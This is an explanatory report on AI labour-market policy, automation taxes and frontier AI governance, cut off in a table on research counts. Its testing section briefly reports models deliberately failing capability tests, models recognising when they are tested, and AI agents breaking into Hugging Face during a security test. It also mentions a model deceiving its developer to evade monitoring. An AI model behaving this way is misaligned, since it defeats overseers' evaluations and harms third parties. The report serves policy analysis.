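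Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, linked Census employment records to Trade Adjustment Assistance petitions and compared people just old enough to qualify with people slightly too young. Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years. It also raised total earnings over four years by about $18,000, mostly because people went back to work sooner. The programme paid for itself even under conservative assumptions, since people who return to work pay taxes and stop claiming unemployment benefits.

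An earlier study of Virginia, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), suggested that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects. If so, wage insurance is probably better for workers near 50, because it doesn't require a year or two in a classroom. Anthropic notes that studies from Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

Wage insurance doesn't help a 22-year-old who never gets a first job, because she has no previous wage to insure. It also can't create jobs. Paying people to accept a job quickly helps almost everyone when there are plenty of vacancies, but when there are few, the insured worker may just get a job that someone else would have taken. That could look like a success in a comparison between eligible and ineligible workers.

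### The case for and against taxing automation

One argument for taxing automation is that US taxes already favour machines. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center points out that a company can deduct the full cost of an AI system immediately but faces many restrictions on deducting the cost of training workers. Employers also pay a 7.65% payroll tax on most wages, which can encourage "so-so" automation. Suppose a worker costs $48,000 a year before that tax, and software that does the same job costs $50,000. The tax raises the cost of the worker to $51,672, so the company buys the software, even though the worker would be cheaper without the tax.

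Another argument for taxing robots is that workers need time to adjust. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles modelled an economy in which older workers in routine jobs can't switch occupations. They found that a government should tax robots while those workers are still in the labour force and drop the tax once they have retired.

The main argument against the tax is that machines also make workers more productive. If the tax raises the price of software that helps nurses, hospitals will buy less of it, and patients and nurses could both lose. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, distinguish between the normal return on capital, which investors need before they will invest, and "rents", which are profits above that level. A tax on robots or computing hardware falls on both, and taxing the normal return discourages investment. A tax on rents alone would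 avoid this problem, although it is hard to tell a rent from a reward for taking a big risk.

Automation is also difficult to define. The same chatbot subscription can replace one accountant and help another take on more clients. One option is to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and AI companies charge for. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood think token taxes should initially apply only to consumers, so that they work like a sales tax and don't distort how businesses produce things. But a tax on consumers' tokens gives employers no reason to keep workers. A tax meant to save jobs therefore has to be different from one meant only to raise revenue, though politicians often promise that a single tax will do both.

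Representative Greg Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on 7 August 2026. Large AI companies would pay a tax based on their token sales or their AI revenue, whichever is higher (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). If a company used an open-weight model, which anyone can download, to reduce its workforce costs, that company would pay the tax instead. The revenue would fund new public jobs in areas such as housing and child care, and the tax rate would rise with unemployment. Because unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, AI companies could face a tax increase for a downturn they didn't cause.

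In September, Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill to create an "AI Horizon Fund", financed by taxes on digital advertising, AI use and AI companies' excess profits. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reported that the fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, to be repaid later. It would support job programmes and raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of previous wages for 26 weeks. The bill had no co-sponsors as of 25 September. Kelly's and Casar's bills will lapse if they don't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

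AI companies have also made proposals. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that token taxes deserved serious study even though they would reduce its profits. According to Fortune, OpenAI suggested in April 2026 that governments rely more on taxes on capital, including corporate income and "sustained AI-driven returns". Anthropic wrote in its 2026 framework that it would support rules and incentives that slow displacement, provided they apply to every company, if disruption exceeds the economy's ability to adapt, at around 10% unemployment.

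At the current scale of job loss, the sensible first step is probably to stop taxing workers more heavily than machines. This would address the best argument for an automation tax without requiring a definition of "robot".

### Cash transfers

Of the cash programmes, unemployment insurance could grow fastest. Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, introduced in October 2026, would set national minimum standards and cover more kinds of workers. According to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026), benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, compared with the usual maximum of 26. Anthropic also makes longer benefits its priority at 10% unemployment. It cites research on the Great Recession and the pandemic that found extended benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work.

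AI could eliminate many of the jobs in an occupation without setting off such a trigger. The US has roughly 1.5 million bookkeeping clerks. If half of them lost their jobs and found no other work, national unemployment would rise by less than half a percentage point.

Other programmes give people cash whether or not they work. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, by Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), reports the largest recent US trial, which randomly assigned 1,000 low-income people to receive $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others to receive $50 a month for comparison. OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had long thought that some kind of basic income might be necessary if AI replaced workers.

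People who received the larger payments worked one to two hours less a week, and the share of them in the labour market fell by 3.9 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Their income from other sources fell by about $1,800 a year. Their payments were $11,400 a year larger than the comparison group's, so they were still about $9,600 a year better off.

Other pilots had better results for employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, found an average increase in employment of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomized pilots. Many of these were small, and an average that counts each pilot equally would give one with 50 recipients as much weight as one with 1,000. The large trial, which suggests a modest reduction in work, is more informative about a national programme.

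The study is less informative about mass automation because its participants lived in an economy with plenty of jobs and knew the money would stop after three years. If there were few jobs, a reduction in work wouldn't matter much, and the main problem would be the cost. Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, compared with total federal revenue of about $5.2 trillion in 2025.

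### What full automation does to the tax base

Much of that federal revenue comes from wages. Korinek and Lockwood worked out what would happen to it if machines could do essentially all economically valuable work. Their model starts with a standard equation for output:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, A is productivity, K is capital (including AI), L is labour, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Workers receive the rest, 1 − α. A tax on wages at rate t therefore raises t × (1 − α) as a share of output. With a 30% tax rate:

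| Workers' share of income | Wage tax revenue, as a share of output | Output needed to raise the same revenue as in the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18% | 1 time |
| 30% | 9% | 2 times |
| 10% | 3% | 6 times |
| 1% | 0.3% | 60 times |

Raising the tax rate on labour doesn't solve the problem, because even a 100% tax can't take more than workers earn. Korinek and Lockwood show that as capital's share of output approaches 100%, the maximum revenue from taxing labour approaches zero as a share of output. US unemployment insurance would be especially vulnerable because the payroll tax it relies on would raise less while more people needed benefits.

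Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption in the first stage of their scenario because people still do most of the consuming then. With a 20% sales tax, a shareholder who buys $500,000 of goods pays $100,000, and someone who buys $20,000 of goods pays $4,000. If the government then gives everyone an equal payment, the poorer person gets back more than they paid in tax. The United States is the only G7 member without a national value-added tax, which is a type of consumption tax.

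In the second stage, AGI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption, which a sales tax doesn't cover. The government would then have to tax the AGI systems' capital directly. In a simple version of the model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4%. A higher rate would give people more now but leave less capital to grow. Taxes on computing hardware and robots, which Korinek and Lockwood advise against in the first stage, make more sense in the second.

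Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, argues that fears of a fall in labour's share of income are overstated and that governments shouldn't change the tax base in anticipation of one. Workers still receive about half of US income, so this is a reasonable argument against replacing income tax now, but a weaker one against preparing to do so, because a country without a value-added tax would need years to build one.

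Wage insurance and tax credits for keeping staff suit small disruptions, but they help only people who have jobs. Anthropic warns that some such measures could make a lasting fall in demand for labour worse by strengthening the link between work and income just when society needs to loosen it. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests new taxes, basic income and shared ownership for a lasting fall, but Anthropic is much less sure of the right answers there than for small disruptions.

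### Public ownership

As capital's share of income grows, income from owning AI companies should grow too, which makes ownership a natural replacement for wages. On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales hand over half of their stock in a one-time tax. His office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual payout would give every American a little over $1,000. The bill had no co-sponsors in late September.

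The fund could not sell its shares, so its payments would have to come from company dividends, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. Fast-growing companies usually pay small dividends or none. Large US companies pay dividends averaging a little over 1% of their share price a year, and at that rate the fund would pay each person about $250 a year. Even the full $1,000 wouldn't replace a salary. To pay everyone $20,000 a year by distributing 5% of its value, the fund would need to be worth about $137 trillion, almost 20 times Sanders' estimate.

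Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would have an incentive to keep the companies from failing. The same incentive could make it reluctant to restrict a dangerous but profitable product. Sanders' answer is an independent commission that would use the public's voting shares to block harmful decisions, but its members would face pressure from voters who had come to rely on the payments.

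Anthropic prefers individual accounts. The US already has investment accounts for children, which can hold only index funds. Anthropic wants to extend eligibility toward all working-age adults and let the accounts hold stakes in AI companies. A $1,000 deposit that grows at 5% a year is worth about $2,400 after 18 years. Anthropic acknowledges that these accounts grow too slowly to compensate anyone who permanently loses a job soon.

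### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donate a significant part of any profits so large that they could only come from a fundamental, economically transformative breakthrough in AI. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to people harmed by the technology.

A fuller report in 2020 included an example of a donation schedule based on a company's profits as a share of world output. The company would donate nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company earns $2.4 trillion, or 2% of it:

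0.01 × ($1.2 trillion − $0.12 trillion) + 0.20 × ($2.4 trillion − $1.2 trillion) ≈ $251 billion

The company would give away about a tenth of its profits. The first threshold is $120 billion, roughly what the most profitable technology companies earn now, so signing would cost almost nothing today. This is the idea's main attraction, because a company may agree to share a fortune while making one still seems unlikely, but resist once it has the money.

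The clause could also send money to countries where AI displaces workers but the government cannot tax the company responsible. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents it as a middle way in case taxes don't capture enough of the profits, and Korinek and Lockwood list it among the measures to put in place before full automation.

But signing would be voluntary, and the companies most determined to keep their profits would have the least reason to sign. A signatory could also avoid large donations by spending its income on data centres instead of reporting it as profit. And if one company earned several percent of world output, a court might struggle to make it pay.

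OpenAI once made a similar commitment. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the company's shares. The nonprofit may do well from the exchange, but OpenAI was able to renegotiate its promise just as investors were starting to see enormous profits as a real possibility.

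## How governments and companies try to govern advanced AI

OpenAI promised to cap its investors' returns, but the company could renegotiate that promise. AI companies have made many other promises about advanced AI, and since 2024 governments have also passed enforceable laws. Researchers were already describing the problems in some detail by 2018, before most of these promises and laws existed.

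### The questions researchers began with

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, set out an early research agenda for the field. It asks readers to imagine that a leading AI lab expects to build systems with superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, in areas such as hacking, persuasion and perhaps AI research itself. The agenda covers what the lab, its rivals and governments would need to know and do. Dafoe sorted the questions into three groups and compared them to the problems of building a new city:

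- The technical landscape is about what AI can do, how fast it will improve and how hard it is to make safe. For a city, this means the price and strength of steel.
- AI politics is about what companies, governments and the public want, and how their rivalry could leave everyone worse off. A city has developers, residents and businesses with conflicting interests.
- Ideal governance is about what people would build if they could cooperate, like a city's master plan.

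Dafoe listed four possible catastrophes: totalitarian governments that nobody can remove, war between great powers, superhuman AI that doesn't share human values, and competition so intense that everyone has to sacrifice what they value to keep up. In each case, most of the harm would fall on people other than those who cause it, including people in other countries and later generations. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore take too much risk.

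In slides from a talk, Dafoe (2019) added a fourth group of questions, about turning long-term goals into near-term policy. By 2023 there was so much research that a literature review, *Advanced AI governance*, set out to "disentangle and consolidate the field".

Dafoe also worked on what good policy would look like. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, didn't try to settle which political values are correct. They asked how the arrival of superintelligence should change the priorities of people with many different values. For example, people who disagree about the importance of economic equality might all have reason to care about it more, or differently, if machines could do almost all work. The paper groups its recommendations, which it calls desiderata, under four headings:

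- Efficiency: put more effort into safety, avoid races between developers, and don't waste the very large potential gains.
- Allocation: give everyone exposed to the risk a share of the benefits, and avoid unnecessary upheaval in who holds wealth and power.
- Population: prevent the mistreatment of digital minds that may be able to suffer, and control how quickly anyone can create them. If digital minds could vote, someone could win elections by making copies.
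- Process: make decisions quickly and with real technical understanding, and protect principles such as consent, which would mean little if an AI could persuade almost anyone of anything.

These recommendations give a direction for change but don't specify how much. A regulator who accepts that decisions should be faster still doesn't know whether to spend three days or three months reviewing a model. The recommendations can also conflict, because officials often decide fastest when they consult no one.

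Today's rules for advanced AI deal mostly with misuse and loss of control, and do much less about totalitarianism or war, where governments themselves are the danger. The July 2026 text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), a bill in Congress, explicitly excluded "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from the risks it covered.

### Binding rules and promises

As of early December 2026, the main measures have very different legal force.

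| Measure | Status | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for the largest models |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's law, with a shorter deadline for most incident reports |
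| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary on paper | Government review of models before release |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | Internal controls, outside auditors, board oversight |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts | Not law | A federal regulator with power over dangerous models |
| US-China talks | Promises, with few published details | A dialogue, a channel for incidents, human control of AI |

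Other states may follow California and New York. Illinois legislators passed a bill on the largest AI models in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI but not its rules for general-purpose models. A European regulator can therefore fine the maker of a frontier model now, but has to wait another year to enforce the rules for hiring software.

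### Which models the rules cover

Suppose a company trains a language model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) on 15 trillion tokens of text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, was about this size.

Lawmakers want to regulate the most capable models, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Several laws therefore use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, measured in FLOP. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. This gives the usual estimate:

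training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", so the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it seems dangerous enough. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, so this model uses too little training compute for either law to apply. The company would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to reach them. In both states, the heaviest duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

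Training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, for several reasons.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the compute needed to train them. If ours used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold.

Training also becomes more efficient. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a company could match a 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP a little over two years later. A fixed threshold would not cover the new model, even though it was just as capable. A company can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which gives the small model much of the larger one's ability using little compute.

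The formula, which multiplies parameters by tokens, covers only the initial training. Companies now do a lot of further training in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. California's law counts that compute too, so a lawyer who uses only the formula will leave it out. No training threshold counts the compute that people use after training, when they let a model think for longer or run a thousand copies of it together.

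Compute is still a reasonable way to decide which models to examine, though not a substitute for examining them. A company can estimate a model's compute in advance, and using it as the test exempts most small developers from the rules.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Companies test frontier models for abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, escaping human oversight and automating AI research. In a typical hacking test, evaluators build a practice network with known weaknesses, give the model tools and count how often it breaks in. They can't ask volunteers to make a real biological weapon, so they use substitutes such as exam questions or harmless laboratory tasks, which people attempt with and without the model's help.

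Passing such a test shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails might still succeed with better instructions, more time or extra software. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold but could pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

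A model can also do badly on a test on purpose. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues found that leading models could, when instructed, fail tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping up their scores on ordinary ones. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, so their good behaviour in tests is less reassuring. Testing can also be dangerous in itself. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were undergoing a security test.

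Even people who agree on the results can disagree about what they mean. In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 over its hacking abilities. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of research on the model. He told reporters he had found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones.

If Stamos was right, restricting Fable 5 did little to stop hackers, who could use another model. But under a rule that allows any model no more dangerous than those already available, one careless release lowers the standard for every company that follows.

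According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the June US executive order provides for the National Security Agency to test AI models on classified benchmarks. Keeping the benchmarks secret makes it harder for companies to train their models to pass them and avoids giving hackers ideas, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the tests are any good.

### Company safety frameworks

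A safety framework is a company's plan for what to do if its tests find something dangerous. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. These plans mostly consist of conditional promises. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the company promises to put certain protections against theft and misuse in place before releasing it.

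Laws increasingly build on these plans. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus that companies should be required to adopt and publish them. The EU's code of practice also calls for such a plan, and companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. In Europe, the maker of our model would need to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, even though California's law doesn't apply to it.

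For larger models, SB 53 lets the state enforce what had been a voluntary safety plan. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, called it the first US law to require transparency about safety plans for the most advanced models. A large developer must publish its plan, follow it, and release a summary of its risk assessment with each new frontier model. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours for most reports.

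The main weakness is that each company writes its own framework. California can fine a company for breaking its promises but not for making weak ones, so companies have a legal reason to keep their frameworks vague. Competition also pushes them toward weaker commitments. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

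The state also needs a way to learn of violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This criticism is mostly fair, although the law protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

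Incident reports will miss some important failures too. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws mostly require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, before an event counts as a critical safety incident. They make an exception when a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might therefore have to be reported only if the agents' behaviour met the legal definition of deception.

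California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine one up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU maximum would be $1.5 billion.

### Outside auditors

So far, AI companies have mostly judged themselves. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump announced on 29 September 2026, is supposed to bring in outsiders. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

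The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company has agreed to do | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety team | December 2026 |
| Sign up an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a schedule for adding technical safeguards | December 2026 |
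| Adopt basic company standards for the safeguards | January 2027 |
| Have independent directors check whether it is keeping its commitments (a goal, not a firm promise) | January 2027 |

The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards. Because the companies write those standards themselves, an auditor could find that a company complies with rules that are too weak. Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the audits themselves have no deadline.

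Auditors have a conflict of interest when the company they examine also pays them, a problem AI auditing shares with accounting. After Enron collapsed in 2001, the United States created a public board to inspect the accountants who audit listed companies, but no comparable body inspects AI auditors yet.

The government could instead do the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. But the paper warns that these checks would be only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates models, to examine each model thoroughly.

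Government assessors might not be impartial either. O'Brien reported that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about using AI in war, and that Anthropic sued. A company in that position could reasonably worry that officials would judge its models by more than their test results.

### When the government blocks a model

The United States has already blocked a frontier model, although no statute sets up a licensing system. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary process for the government to examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any authority to require licences or advance approval, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

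Less than two weeks later, the administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline to comply. On 26 June the government let a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations use Mythos 5, the more powerful of the two. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, remained unavailable. OpenAI meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved, and said this kind of process shouldn't become permanent.

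Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, described the arrangement as "No law. No process. No oversight." The administration had at least acted quickly, which Bostrom and colleagues thought would be essential in a transition to superintelligence. But they also wanted decisions to be accountable, and it is hard to hold officials to account when nobody else can read the criteria they apply.

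The process became more formal over the summer but no more public. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials had finished a framework for evaluating models by their 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still secret in September. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the result as a de facto licensing system and noted that the range of models it covers was unclear. The maker of our 400-billion-parameter model therefore couldn't look up whether it needed to take part.

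The Japanese technology site クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026) reported that the US AI safety review excludes open-weight models. The reported exemption is odd because advance review matters more for these models. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline because the model ran on computers it controlled, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it.

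The EU doesn't require approval before release, but its Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A published law sets out this authority and courts can review its use, which seems a better basis for such a drastic power. The Commission has had it only since August, though, and may be slow to use it.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress could replace the informal American system with a legal one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

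| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Conditions for release | Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | Every advanced model needs approval | No binding federal safety standards |
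| Stage | Discussion draft | Introduced on 3 December | Revised version of a July bill |

Trahan's July version had three Republican sponsors, including Jay Obernolte, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). Obernolte has not signed on to the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking.

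The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. A model can do harm inside a company before any customer sees it, for example by stealing data or interfering with research. The act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose an immediate danger.

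Its most unusual provision would let CAISI limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow, or limit the inputs to development, and require companies to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that, in practice, this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs would be much easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because inspectors can count chips and operating hours. Measuring capabilities would require an agreed scale, and a company might not know it had exceeded its limit until training was over.

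The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after Congress passed it. That delay is normal for a new regulator, which has to hire staff and write standards, but frontier companies replace their models several times in that time.

None of the three bills is likely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends in early January. Democrats then retake Congress, which improves the prospects for new versions, but President Trump could veto them. His administration already has much of the power that MONITOR would write into law, but without the procedures the bill would add.

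### Talks between the United States and China

A US law can't stop a Chinese company from training a dangerous model in China, and American companies often cite Chinese competition as a reason not to slow down. This is the race Dafoe worried about in 2018. An agreement between the two countries could in principle let both take more time.

International work on AI safety has been losing momentum since Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. CSIS observes that international meetings have shifted focus from safety to national sovereignty, investment and adoption. Direct talks between the United States and China have made some progress. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, rather than AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according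 to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) describes two rather different accounts of the meeting. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but didn't specify any, while China's account emphasised keeping AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

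A promise made only in one official's remarks is almost impossible to enforce. The incident channel is more modest but probably more useful. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials would urgently want to know whether the US government had ordered it.

A stronger agreement might limit training compute, and each side would need to check that the other was complying. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. For our example model, that means:

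3.6 × 10^25 / (4 × 10^14) = 9 × 10^10 chip-seconds

A cluster of 16,000 chips could do this in about 65 days, using roughly 20 megawatts of power. Inspectors could find a building that size. But large AI data centres use hundreds of megawatts, so a country could run the training in part of one and say that the chips were being used to answer customers' questions. To tell the difference, inspectors would need records from the chips or access to the software, which could expose commercial and military secrets.

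In his agenda, Dafoe asked whether outsiders could verify an AI system's safety without intrusive inspection. Researchers have since proposed chips that keep tamper-resistant records of their use, which might let inspectors confirm how much training took place without seeing the model. The United States and China would have to install such chips, or agree on another method, before either could rely on the other's promise to keep to a limit.

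## How much work each area receives

People who work on long-range governance often say that too few researchers study problems like verifying a limit on training compute. The best-known figure is Brundage's 2017 estimate that less than 10% of AI policy work was about highly capable future systems. He added that the work on near-term issues such as driverless cars and drones was larger and growing faster. He gave no count to support the estimate and didn't say whether he meant people, papers or money.

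Brundage's guide has a "nearly comprehensive" list of places for long-term policy research, with only eight entries. Three are AI developers (DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI), and the guide also suggests some of the eight for short-term research. 80,000 Hours revised the guide after 2017, so the list may be slightly later than his estimate. An early essay, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at perhaps 20 to 50, with only "a handful" of people working on strategy or policy from a long-term perspective. A handful would be under 10% of almost any field, so Brundage's estimate was probably right at the time.

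### People

According to a September 2025 estimate, the equivalent of 500 people worked full-time on the non-technical side of AI safety, which includes governance, policy and advocacy, up from about 100 in 2022. The number working on technical safety research grew from about 300 to 600 over the same period.

The compiler searched the web for AI safety organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many of their staff worked on the subject. The 2025 list has 45 non-technical organisations with 489 staff in total.

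Some of those organisations work only partly on advanced AI. The count includes 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 people each, are better known for studying present harms. Counting only a quarter of the staff at all three would lower the total by only about 40.

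The omissions could be larger. The non-technical list includes OpenAI and DeepMind but not Anthropic. Critics pointed out that academics who don't describe their work as AI safety are also missing, as are many Chinese groups on the technical side.

The growth since 2022 is probably exaggerated, because the first count most likely missed a lot of people. About 295 of the 489 people worked at organisations that already existed in 2022. If the earlier figure of 100 was right, those organisations roughly tripled in size in three years. Some did grow quickly. For example, GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes an increase from about 30 staff to 40 in one year, but even three years at that pace would multiply the staff by only 2.4.

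Many of the 489 people also aren't researchers. About 85 work for government bodies such as the EU's AI Office, and about 80 work for advocacy groups. The remaining 325 or so do research or other work.

Google Scholar profiles also suggest growth. In 2022, 45 researchers listed "AI governance" as an interest, and by 2025 more than 300 did. But researchers choose these labels themselves, so the count can include someone who studies bias in hiring software, and some of those listed in 2025 may have been doing the same work in 2022 under another label.

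The field employs few people, but it doesn't seem to lack applicants. GovAI received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships in 2025, nearly double the year before, and took about 80 fellows. Many applicants were probably unsuitable or applied to several programmes at once, but more than 200 applications per place is hard to reconcile with a lack of interest. GovAI's research team had only 17 people at the end of that growth, and some of them study job exposure and labour policy, so even GovAI doesn't work only on long-range governance.

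A comparable figure for near-term policy is hard to produce because many of the people who work on it would not describe their field as AI. An engineer who rewrites a brake standard for cars without pedals would say they work on vehicle safety, and an economist who evaluates wage insurance would say they work on labour markets. Both contribute to near-term AI policy, but a web search for AI organisations would miss them.

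### Papers

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, provide the largest count of papers. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched for keywords associated with AI safety or AI ethics, and used a language model to remove irrelevant results. They then sorted the remaining 6,442 papers by their keywords:

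| Type of paper | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 2,874 | 44.6% |
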